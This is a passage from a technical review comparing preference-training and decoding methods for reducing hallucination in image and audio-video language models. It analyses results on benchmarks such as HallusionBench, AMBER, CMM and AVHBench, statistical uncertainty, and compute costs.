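HallusionBench tests whether the gains carry over to new image sources, since it uses visual illusions and pictures that contradict familiar facts. Ordinary DPO made both the 7B and 13B models slightly less accurate on it than they were before training, while SymMPO made both more accurate. mDPO slightly improved the 7B model's accuracy but reduced the 13B model's.

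Liu and colleagues report one run of each method and no error bars, but the number of questions gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 1.5 points on HallusionBench (1,129 questions) and 1.2 points on MMStar (1,500 questions). On HallusionBench, SymMPO leads DPO by 4.1 points with the 7B model and 5.1 with the 13B model, which is probably more than chance. Its 1.5-point lead over mDPO with the 7B model is only about 17 questions. The MMStar differences are also too small to rank the methods, though the scores show no sign that training damaged general ability. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which could be larger.

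A stricter HallusionBench measure counts an image only if the model answers every question about it correctly. The untrained 7B model managed this for 40 of the 346 images, compared with 27 after DPO, 33 after mDPO and 47 after SymMPO. Ordinary DPO therefore cost the model about a third of the images on which it had been fully consistent. (The judge was DeepSeek-V3 instead of the usual GPT-4, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those in other papers.)

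### Why ordinary DPO won on image descriptions

The order is reversed on Object HalBench, and unfamiliar images are unlikely to be the reason. The test uses CHAIR, which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* defined for COCO images and their object labels. COCO is also one of SymMPO's training sources. The task differs more than the images do, since Object HalBench requires long descriptions.

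Liu and colleagues blame errors in their training captions, which they argue matter more for detailed descriptions than for yes/no or multiple-choice questions. But DPO used the same captions, so the errors alone don't explain why mDPO and SymMPO suffered more.

The ablations don't support either of two possible reasons for this. The first is that the reward anchor makes the model imitate the faulty answers more closely, but removing the anchor from SymMPO raised the share of descriptions with an invented object from 19.5 to 21.6 percent. The second is that SymMPO also trains on an answer to a second image, which doubles its exposure to faulty captions. But removing the loss that compares answers across the two images lowered the share only from 19.5 to 18.1 percent, and mDPO, which doesn't use an answer to the second image, had nearly the same rate as SymMPO.

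The two error rates on Object HalBench suggest a simpler explanation. Let n be the average number of objects that a description mentions, and let k be the average number of invented objects in those descriptions that contain any. Then

$$\frac{n}{k}=\frac{\text{share of descriptions with an invented object}}{\text{share of mentioned objects that are invented}}$$

For the 7B model, this ratio is 2.03 before training, 1.47 after DPO, 1.97 after mDPO and 2.01 after SymMPO. If k is about the same for each method, the DPO model's descriptions mention about 27 percent fewer objects than the SymMPO model's. For the 13B model, the difference is about 11 percent.

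Ordinary DPO still has the lower error rate per object mentioned, but on the 7B model it leads SymMPO by only 0.9 points on that measure, compared with 6.6 points per description. This calculation depends on the assumption about k, which the published figures can't confirm. The smaller gap fits the suspicion that DPO reduced hallucination partly by making the model say less.

### Six methods on five tests

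Deng and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They trained two 7B models with six methods on either synthetic or edited image pairs and tested them on five benchmarks. HallusionBench again covers unusual images. AMBER and CRPE contain mostly familiar kinds of questions about objects, attributes and relations. R-Bench uses corrupted images, and BLINK covers 14 visual tasks, many of them unlike anything in the training set. The table gives the results for LLaVA-OneVision with three of the methods. The overall score averages the five benchmarks, including some measures not shown.

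| Training | Overall | HallusionBench | AMBER relations | CRPE relations | R-Bench, clean | R-Bench, corrupted | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.46 | 53.84 | 75.98 | 65.26 | 71.96 | 66.16 | 44.82 |
| DPO, synthetic pairs | 64.97 | 57.95 | 82.85 | 71.76 | 69.03 | 63.23 | 47.20 |
| mDPO, synthetic pairs | 65.70 | 63.21 | 74.80 | 71.24 | 70.25 | 63.03 | 47.25 |
| IC-VCO, synthetic pairs | 66.26 | 62.15 | 73.20 | 71.75 | 71.05 | 65.25 | 48.92 |
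| DPO, edited pairs | 66.08 | 63.34 | 80.99 | 71.53 | 68.43 | 64.05 | 47.75 |
| mDPO, edited pairs | 66.24 | 63.90 | 76.39 | 71.93 | 70.10 | 64.50 | 47.99 |
| IC-VCO, edited pairs | 66.82 | 62.54 | 73.96 | 72.52 | 72.08 | 66.68 | 49.01 |

The rise from 62.46 to 64.97 combines the effects of fine-tuning and DPO, because the first row is for the original model, while the models in every other row were fine-tuned before preference training. Comparisons between the trained models are safer.

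The DPO baseline is also stronger than usual. Each training example contains two images and the correct answer for each, with no other rejected answers, so DPO must have used each image's correct answer as the rejected answer for the other. A model can't learn to rank these answers from the text alone, as explained in the discussion of mirrored pairs.

This also affects the comparison with SymMPO. Without its ordinary response-pair term, SymMPO compares the two correct answers under each image, as this version of DPO does, but adds an anchor and the penalty for unequal margins. The altered SymMPO led DPO by 0.05 to 1.71 points in the four comparisons. These results are evidence about the anchor and the penalty, but they don't show how the full method compares with DPO on ordinary preference data.

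With synthetic pairs, mDPO's overall lead over DPO on LLaVA-OneVision came entirely from HallusionBench, where it scored 5.2 points higher averaged over the test's three measures. Its average on AMBER was 1.9 points lower than DPO's. With edited pairs, DPO's accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 57.95 to 63.34 percent, and mDPO's overall lead shrank from 0.73 to 0.16 points. Better pairs thus gave DPO most of the benefit that mDPO's image comparison had provided. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, mDPO still led by 1.62 points with edited pairs, mainly because it did better on R-Bench and CRPE.

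IC-VCO had the highest overall score for both models and both kinds of pair. Some of its leads are small, such as 0.26 points over the next-best method, and Deng and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Its consistency across the four comparisons is therefore better evidence for IC-VCO than the size of any one lead.

### Corrupted images

After training with synthetic pairs, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on R-Bench's corrupted images fell from 66.16 percent to 63.23 percent with DPO, 63.03 percent with mDPO and 65.25 percent with IC-VCO. The training pairs contained no deliberately corrupted images, so the gains don't seem to carry over to this new kind of input.

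But accuracy on the clean versions fell too. The gap between clean and corrupted images was 5.80 points before training and remained 5.80 after training with either DPO or IC-VCO. These two methods made the model slightly worse at R-Bench's questions in general, but not more sensitive to corruption. mDPO widened the gap to 7.22 points.

Most of the published scores differ by multiples of about 0.2 points, as they would on a test of about 500 questions. If the test is that size, a three-point drop is about 15 questions and each score has a standard error of about two points, so a single drop could be due to chance. But all six methods trained on synthetic pairs left LLaVA-OneVision below its starting accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, which makes chance a less likely explanation. All six share the initial fine-tuning stage, which may have caused some or all of the loss.

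LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave started about ten points lower on the corrupted images and improved with every method. DPO with synthetic pairs raised its accuracy on them from 55.96 to 58.99 percent, and mDPO raised it to 60.40 percent. The same training data may help a weaker model and slightly harm a stronger one, but two models are too few to establish this.

With the edited pairs, five of the six methods did less harm to LLaVA-OneVision's performance on corrupted images. Only IC-VCO scored above the untrained model, with 66.68 percent on corrupted images (a gain of 0.5 points) and 72.08 percent on clean ones (a gain of 0.1). Because these gains are so small, it's safer to conclude that IC-VCO avoided a loss than that it made the model more robust.

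A method can also train for robustness directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, have the model answer the same question about an original image and about a copy with Gaussian noise. The answer to the noisy copy becomes the rejected one. To make the chosen answer more accurate, they generate it by comparing the model's scores for each possible next token with the two images:

$$(1+\lambda)\,s_{\text{clean}}-\lambda\,s_{\text{noisy}}$$

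Suppose λ is 1 and two tokens both score 2.0 with the clean image. With the noisy image, the first scores 1.0 and the second still scores 2.0. Their final scores are 3.0 and 2.0, so the model favours the first token, which depends more on the clean image. The model chooses only among tokens that are plausible with the clean image, which keeps the answer coherent.

P2-DPO also builds pairs from the part of the image that receives the most attention. The chosen answer comes from the original image with an added close-up of that region, and the rejected answer comes from a copy with the region partly erased. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained model handles degraded images better. Improvement under blur or compression would be evidence that the gains carry over, but improvement under Gaussian noise would only show that the model had learned to cope with the corruption used to make its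 training pairs.

### An exchange between objects and relations

The AMBER scores in the table differ sharply on questions about relations, such as whether two objects are touching. With synthetic pairs, DPO raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on these questions from 75.98 to 82.85 percent, while mDPO and IC-VCO lowered it to 74.80 and 73.20 percent. The pattern across all six methods suggests that the reward anchor is involved. The ranges below cover three methods each.

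| AMBER relations (%) | OneVision, synthetic | OneVision, edited | NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | NeXT-Interleave, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| No anchor (DPO, V-DPO, S-VCO) | 81.7–83.7 | 79.1–81.6 | 78.5–79.2 | 76.2–79.2 |
| Anchor (mDPO, SymMPO, IC-VCO) | 73.2–75.5 | 74.0–76.4 | 75.6–77.2 | 70.5–74.6 |

In all four settings, every method without an anchor beat every method with one. On AMBER's questions about whether an object exists, the order is exactly reversed. In the only direct test of the anchor's effect, Deng and colleagues removed it from IC-VCO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited pairs. Accuracy on relations rose from 70.47 to 73.56 percent, but accuracy on existence fell from 92.73 to 90.90 percent.

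The small number of edits that change a relation can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears with the synthetic pairs.

The anchored models may not have become worse at perceiving relations. CRPE also tests relations, but with multiple-choice questions, and all six methods raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on them from 65.26 percent to between 71 and 73 percent. AMBER's questions call for "yes" or "no", so a change in how readily a model says "yes" could raise its accuracy on one group of questions and lower it on another. Measuring accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would test this.

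### New visual abilities

BLINK is the most demanding of the five tests of whether the gains carry over, because it covers many visual abilities that the preference pairs never target. LLaVA-OneVision improved on it by two to four points with every method. With the five older methods, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave stayed within 0.6 points of its original 45.13 percent, whichever pairs were used. IC-VCO raised its score to 48.93 percent with synthetic pairs and 49.44 percent with edited pairs.

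IC-VCO's advantage may come from training on inputs with several images. Some BLINK tasks require a model to compare images, and IC-VCO is the only one of the six methods that trains with two images in the same input. Its initial fine-tuning also included inputs with several images. Separate results for BLINK's single-image and multi-image tasks would show whether the gain extends to single-image tasks.

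None of the five benchmarks tests professional work in a field such as medicine. Deng and colleagues warn that models trained with IC-VCO may still give misleading answers in medical diagnosis, legal evidence analysis and autonomous driving, and that these uses need further validation and human oversight.

### General tests for omni models

Chaubey and colleagues tested whether MoD-DPO affects abilities other than resisting hallucination. They used DailyOmni for questions that involve both sound and picture, MVBench for video understanding, and MMAU for understanding of sound effects, music and speech. The training pairs are built on questions about whether something is visible or audible, or on requests to describe one modality.

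| Model and training | DailyOmni (%) | MVBench (%) | MMAU (%) | MMAU, speech only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.34 | 69.61 | 64.62 | 59.32 |
| + DPO | 51.44 | 68.21 | 65.19 | 58.34 |
| + OmniDPO | 50.07 | 68.89 | 65.52 | 59.11 |
| + MoD-DPO++ | 53.82 | 71.02 | 66.33 | 59.24 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 30.55 | 62.56 | 66.75 | 64.26 |
| + DPO | 34.13 | 63.18 | 66.91 | 64.23 |
| + OmniDPO | 34.33 | 64.42 | 67.73 | 63.38 |
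| + MoD-DPO++ | 36.60 | 64.32 | 68.30 | 64.91 |

MoD-DPO++ improved both models on all three tests, which is good evidence that reducing hallucinations didn't weaken their general ability. The DailyOmni result is the most interesting because training a model to ignore one modality could easily have made it worse at combining modalities.

However, ordinary DPO produced much of the DailyOmni gain. On the same training pairs, it accounted for 4.1 of the 6.5 points gained by Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6 of the 6.1 gained by MiniCPM-o. The methods differed more clearly on MVBench for Qwen2.5-Omni, where DPO lowered the score by 1.4 points and MoD-DPO++ raised it by 1.4. DPO's longer training may have caused some of that drop.

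Part of the improvement on DailyOmni may come from answer format. Before training, MiniCPM-o scored only 23.09 percent on the 60-second clips, no better than guessing among four options. Chaubey and colleagues extract the chosen option from each response automatically, so a response in an unexpected form could count as wrong. Training might have raised the score simply by making the answers easier to extract. Comparing the share of unreadable answers before and after training would show whether it did.

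Speech scores improved least. All the methods left Qwen2.5-Omni slightly below its starting score on MMAU's speech questions, while MoD-DPO++ raised its music score from 68.34 to 71.60 percent. MiniCPM-o gained 0.65 points on speech. Chaubey and colleagues claim consistent gains, which is true of the average scores but not of every kind of sound. One likely reason for the weaker speech results is that the training questions are about which objects and events are audible, not what people say.

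OmniDialog tests conversations with several turns, while the training pairs contain only single questions. On its audio-visual part, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 83.91 percent before further training, 84.18 percent after OmniDPO, 83.96 percent after MoD-DPO and 85.86 percent after MoD-DPO++. Almost all of the gain appeared only when the language-prior penalty was added, yet the penalty as printed has no effect on training. Chaubey and colleagues give no result for ordinary DPO on this test, so it's unclear whether the modality-specific terms were needed.

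### From one modality to another

There is very little evidence on whether the gains carry over to a modality not used in training. mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO train on images and were evaluated only on images. The omni methods mostly train on sound and video together.

OmniDPO's ablation comes closest to a transfer experiment. Adding only the sound comparison improved accuracy on false sights, but adding only the video comparison made the model worse at judging sounds. This only partly tests transfer, because the ordinary response pairs in both runs still used sound and video. A stronger tendency to answer "no" could also explain some of the improvement.

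ACPO focuses on sound, and its design limits what it can show about transfer to pictures. Training changed only the audio layer of the main model. A video without a soundtrack doesn't use that layer, so training can't affect the model's answers about it. Baid and colleagues therefore left out CMM's tests of language and vision alone. On videos with a soundtrack, training made the model's descriptions of the picture slightly worse.

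A direct test would be to train an omni model's language component on preference pairs about silent video, then ask the model about audio without video. Training a second copy on audio-only pairs and testing it on silent video would show whether transfer works equally well in both directions.

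## Costs, and what other methods achieve

Preference training runs the model on each answer (a forward pass) and then works out how to change its weights (a backward pass), which takes about twice as much computation. If an example needs g passes through the trained model with gradients, n without gradients, and r through the reference model, its cost in forward passes is about

$$3g+n+r$$

This formula almost exactly reproduces the computing totals that Chaubey and colleagues published for DPO, OmniDPO and both versions of MoD-DPO. The figures in the other rows below come from applying it to the published losses.

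| Loss | With gradients | Without gradients | Reference model | Total | Extra material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | None |
| V-DPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | None |
| mDPO | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | A cropped image |
| MoD-DPO | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | Corrupted sound and video |
| MoD-DPO++ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 | Corrupted sound and video |
| OmniDPO | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | Corrupted sound and video |
| SymMPO | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | A second image with its own correct answer |
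| IC-VCO | 8 | 0 | 8 | 32 | A second image with its own correct answer |

SymMPO and IC-VCO train on two images per example, so they use 10 and 16 passes per image, respectively. IC-VCO needs more compute than 16 single-image passes would, because half of its passes include both images and therefore process more tokens.

The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its probabilities once and reuse them in later epochs. They can't do this for MoD-DPO's four extra passes, because those use the model being trained. MoD-DPO++ adds two reference passes for the language-prior penalty, which, as printed, has no effect on training.

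A method that needs more computation per step can still need less overall if it converges in fewer steps. Chaubey and colleagues report that DPO converged after 5,000 steps and 4.3 hours, OmniDPO after 3,000 steps and 3.0 hours, and MoD-DPO++ after 1,500 steps and 1.8 hours. By their estimate, MoD-DPO++ needed about half as much computation as DPO. However, they illustrate convergence with the training loss, and a flat training loss doesn't show that accuracy has stopped improving.

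In the main comparison by Chaubey and colleagues, the baselines trained for more epochs than MoD-DPO++. By the count above, DPO used 2.3 times as much computation as MoD-DPO++, and OmniDPO used 4.6 times as much. A larger computing budget therefore can't explain MoD-DPO++'s lead, although the longer training may have harmed the baselines.

Preparing the data can take more effort than running the extra passes. Cropping an image takes almost no effort, but making MoD-DPO's pairs and the edited images for IC-VCO relies on large models at several steps. The full SymMPO loss needs a separate rejected answer as well as a correct answer for each image. Deng and colleagues released their edited images so that others don't have to repeat the work. On-policy pairs are harder to share because each new model has to generate its own answers.

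### Contrastive and modality-adaptive decoding

Developers can also change how the model chooses each token without changing its weights. One way is contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for clean and degraded inputs. P2-DPO uses the same calculation to generate its chosen answers. Audio-visual contrastive decoding (AVCD) extends this to sound and video, but it doesn't account for which modality the question is about.

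Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, add that step. Their method, modality-adaptive decoding, first asks the model whether the question requires audio, video or both. It converts the scores of those three words into weights w_a, w_v and w_av, which add up to 1. For every token of the answer, it then runs the model on the clean clip, on copies with only the sound or only the picture corrupted, and on a copy with both corrupted. If L(v, a) is a token's score with video v and sound a, and a prime marks a corrupted input, collecting the terms of their formula gives

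$$\begin{aligned}&2(1+\gamma w_{av})\,L(v,a)+\big[1+\gamma(w_v-w_{av})\big]L(v,a')\\&+\big[1+\gamma(w_a-w_{av})\big]L(v',a)-\gamma(w_v+w_a)\,L(v',a')\end{aligned}$$

with γ = 2.5. *CAD* (2026) interprets the coefficients in the same way: a modality gains weight when it is more relevant than the combination, and the negative term suppresses tokens that come mainly from the language prior.

Suppose a model is asked whether a silent hammer in a video is making a sound, and it gives "audio" a weight of 1. Suppose also that its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is 1 for the clean clip, 2 with the sound corrupted, −1 with the picture corrupted, and 0.5 with both corrupted. Ordinary decoding would answer "yes". Modality-adaptive decoding gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3.5 × (−1) − 2.5 × 0.5 = −0.75, so it answers "no".

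With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this raised accuracy on CMM's over-reliance questions from 72.7 to 81.4 percent and on AVHBench's two hallucination tasks from 76.9 to 81.6 percent. Choosing the right modality explains only part of the improvement, because with VideoLLaMA2, equal weights raised the CMM score from 73.5 to 79.4 percent, and question-specific weights raised it further to 81.3 percent.

### CaRe: steering towards the relevant modality

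Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, change the model's internal state instead of its token scores. Their method, CaRe, has three steps:

1. The model receives only the text of the question and predicts whether it requires audio, video or both.
2. If the prediction is audio or video, the model answers again with only that modality. CaRe keeps the original answer if the two agree.
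3. If they disagree, CaRe runs the full clip again and moves the model's internal state towards its state in the single-modality run.

The change applies to the last token of the prompt, in the final three layers of the language model:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\,(h_r-h)$$

Here h is the state with both modalities and h_r is the state with only the relevant one. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, α falls from 0.8 in the first of these layers to 0.5 in the last when confidence in the single-modality answer is high, and from 0.5 to 0.2 when it is not.

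Mi and colleagues tested CaRe on AVHBench's two hallucination tasks and on the two CMM categories for over-reliance on vision and on sound. The table gives overall accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, CMM (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AVHBench (%) | MiniCPM-o 2.6, CMM (%) | MiniCPM-o 2.6, AVHBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 70.5 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| AVCD | 69.1 | 79.2 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
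| Modality-adaptive decoding | 72.5 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| CaRe | 85.9 | 82.3 | 86.9 | 80.2 |

The CMM gain doesn't come just from answering "no" more often. In the category for over-reliance on vision, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of false reports fell from 57 to 31 percent. It still confirmed about 95 percent of the things that were present.

The size of CaRe's AVHBench gain is doubtful because two published results conflict. When MiniCPM-o's original and single-modality answers disagreed on false sounds, the single-modality answer was right 48.6 percent of the time. The questions are yes/no, so the original answer was right the other 51.4 percent. CaRe was right in 59.4 percent of these disagreements, a gain of 7.9 points over the original answer. It changes nothing when the answers agree, so its gain across all questions can't exceed 7.9 points.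 Yet the main results show a gain of 8.9 points, from 72.8 to 81.7 percent.

This may be because the starting scores come from a different evaluation. After rounding, they match the scores Chen and colleagues published with OmniDPO for both models and both tasks. Mi and colleagues may have used the same evaluation procedure or taken the scores from that paper.

### What recovered answers say about training

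Mi and colleagues also removed the competing modality to test whether the models could correct their errors. The models corrected 52.9 to 74.4 percent of their errors on CMM and 31.9 to 46.2 percent on AVHBench, depending on the model and category. Mi and colleagues call these recoverable errors modality misrouting, and conclude that the models often still have access to the relevant evidence.

But in a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so a model that answered at random after losing a modality would recover half of its errors. That is more than the models recovered on AVHBench. The recovery rate also doesn't count correct answers that become wrong.

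On AVHBench, the single-modality answer was right in 48.6 to 60.4 percent of disagreements, so always switching to it would break nearly as many answers as it fixed in most of the tests. The CMM results are much stronger evidence of misrouting. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, CaRe gained 123 correct answers there from 167 disagreements, so the single-modality answer was right in at least 74 percent of them.

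The CMM result suggests that adding an invariance term to training could repair many errors without improving the model's perception. Developers could use confident single-modality answers as training targets, much as IC-VCO uses two-image preferences to train single-image ones. On AVHBench, such targets would often be wrong. More than half of the AVHBench errors remained when the model had only the relevant modality, so interference can't be their only cause. Repeating the test before and after MoD-DPO training and counting both repaired and spoiled answers would show whether training removes the same errors as CaRe.

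### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Papers report very different baseline scores for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The CMM scores below for Chaubey and colleagues are the mean of the accuracies on present and absent items.

| Source and method | False sights (%) | False sounds (%) | CMM, over-reliance on vision (%) | CMM, over-reliance on sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaubey and colleagues, untrained | 84.15 | 77.38 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
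| Chaubey and colleagues, MoD-DPO++ | 88.19 | 83.40 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| Chung and colleagues, ordinary decoding | 80.7 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 72.3 |
| Chung and colleagues, modality-adaptive decoding | 84.4 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 84.3 |
| Mi and colleagues, ordinary decoding | 74.1 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
| Mi and colleagues, modality-adaptive decoding | 85.0 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| Mi and colleagues, CaRe | 85.1 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 89.8 |

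On false sounds, MoD-DPO++ has the highest final score, but CaRe has the largest gain. The starting scores differ by almost ten points, so neither figure shows which method is better.

Modality-adaptive decoding reached nearly the same AVHBench scores in both papers that tested it, although the starting scores differed by five to seven points. This is another reason to think that Mi and colleagues' starting scores are too low for their setup, which would exaggerate the gains of every decoding method they tested. On CMM, modality-adaptive decoding gained about 12 points in the paper that introduced it but only 2 in Mi and colleagues' rerun. CaRe's large lead over it on CMM therefore depends on a rerun that did not reproduce the original result.

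The gap is even wider on Daily-Omni, the general test of sound and video. Chaubey and colleagues report 47.3 percent for untrained Qwen2.5-Omni and 30.6 percent for untrained MiniCPM-o. Mi and colleagues report 61.5 and 61.0 percent for the same models, well above even the MoD-DPO++ models. CaRe added no more than half a point. These differences strengthen the suspicion that part of MoD-DPO's improvement on this test came from answers becoming easier to extract.

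Chaubey and colleagues provide a more useful comparison by testing both methods in a single setup. On Qwen2.5-Omni, AVCD raised the average over AVHBench's three tasks from 72.07 to 75.57 percent, and MoD-DPO++ raised it to 80.42 percent. But one of those tasks is judging whether sound and picture match, and MoD-DPO++ gained most on it. They don't report AVCD's score on each task. If AVCD left the matching score unchanged, it would average 86.0 percent on the two hallucination tasks, compared with 85.8 percent for MoD-DPO++.

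On CMM, which has no matching task, MoD-DPO++ led AVCD by 2.0 points on present items and 1.6 on absent ones, or about 43 of the 2,400 questions. Chaubey and colleagues tuned MoD-DPO's weights but used AVCD's default settings, so this lead is only modest evidence that training works better than contrastive decoding. They did not test modality-adaptive decoding or CaRe, and Mi and colleagues did not test preference training.

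### Reinforcement learning that rewards use of the image

GRPO needs no preference pairs, only a way to score the model's own answers, such as checking them against a known correct answer. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) applies its method, PAPO, to GRPO and a later variant, DAPO. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also builds on GRPO, and analyses how Qwen2.5-VL-7B divides its attention among the image, the question and the text it has already written.

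In principle, reinforcement learning could reward a model for depending on the image, using the KL divergence from MoD-DPO's sensitivity term, which compares the model's outputs for a clean and a corrupted image. Training would estimate the objective from sampled answers, so it would need neither the Bradley-Terry model nor a partition function. The term could also change the model's probabilities directly, whereas in MoD-DPO it only changes the weight of each pair. But a model could get this reward by answering differently whenever an image looks damaged, the same shortcut that the input-pair loss allows. The reward for correct answers would have to prevent this shortcut.

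Reinforcement learning also takes more computation per question. With eight sampled answers, the gradient passes alone equal 24 forward passes by the earlier count, whereas a DPO pair takes 8. The model must also generate the answers first, token by token. Deng and colleagues list avoiding this sampling as one of DPO's advantages. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization* saves some computation by omitting the KL penalty, so it needs no reference-model passes.

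The published gains don't show whether reinforcement learning or preference training makes better use of images. The GRPO experiments on geometry and plots measured accuracy on questions with a checkable answer, while most preference losses target hallucination. A fair comparison would train the same model with each method, using the same images, questions and amount of computation, then test both versions for accuracy and hallucination.

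### When a modality-specific loss is the better choice

A modality-specific loss makes most sense when developers can train the model and expect to use it heavily, because, unlike decoding methods, it adds no computation to each answer. Mi and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at an average of 4.4 seconds per question in the ordinary run, 4.8 with AVCD, 6.7 with CaRe and 16.6 with modality-adaptive decoding.

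MoD-DPO++ converged in 1.8 hours on eight H100 processors, or 14.4 processor-hours. If each question is answered on one comparable processor, CaRe's extra time would exceed this total after about 22,000 questions, and modality-adaptive decoding's would after about 4,200. Counting the time needed to prepare the training data would raise both numbers. Decoding may use less processor time overall for a small project or a model that developers replace often.

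CaRe needs a fixed set of answers to compare, such as "yes" and "no", so it can't yet correct open-ended descriptions. Contrastive decoding can correct them, but it has to run the model on extra inputs for every token. Preference losses work with both descriptions and short answers. Reinforcement learning is a natural alternative when each question has a checkable answer that requires the image.

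Before choosing a loss, developers can test the model on a sample of questions, giving it only the relevant modality. If this corrects many more answers than it breaks, the full input contains evidence that the model isn't using, and a loss with an invariance term is worth trying. If the errors remain, better encoders or training data are more likely to help. For image models, ordinary DPO on mirrored pairs is a sensible baseline, since with carefully edited images it achieved most of mDPO's benefit on LLaVA-OneVision. An extra loss term is worth adding only if it beats that baseline on the developers' own questions without making the model miss more of what is in the input.
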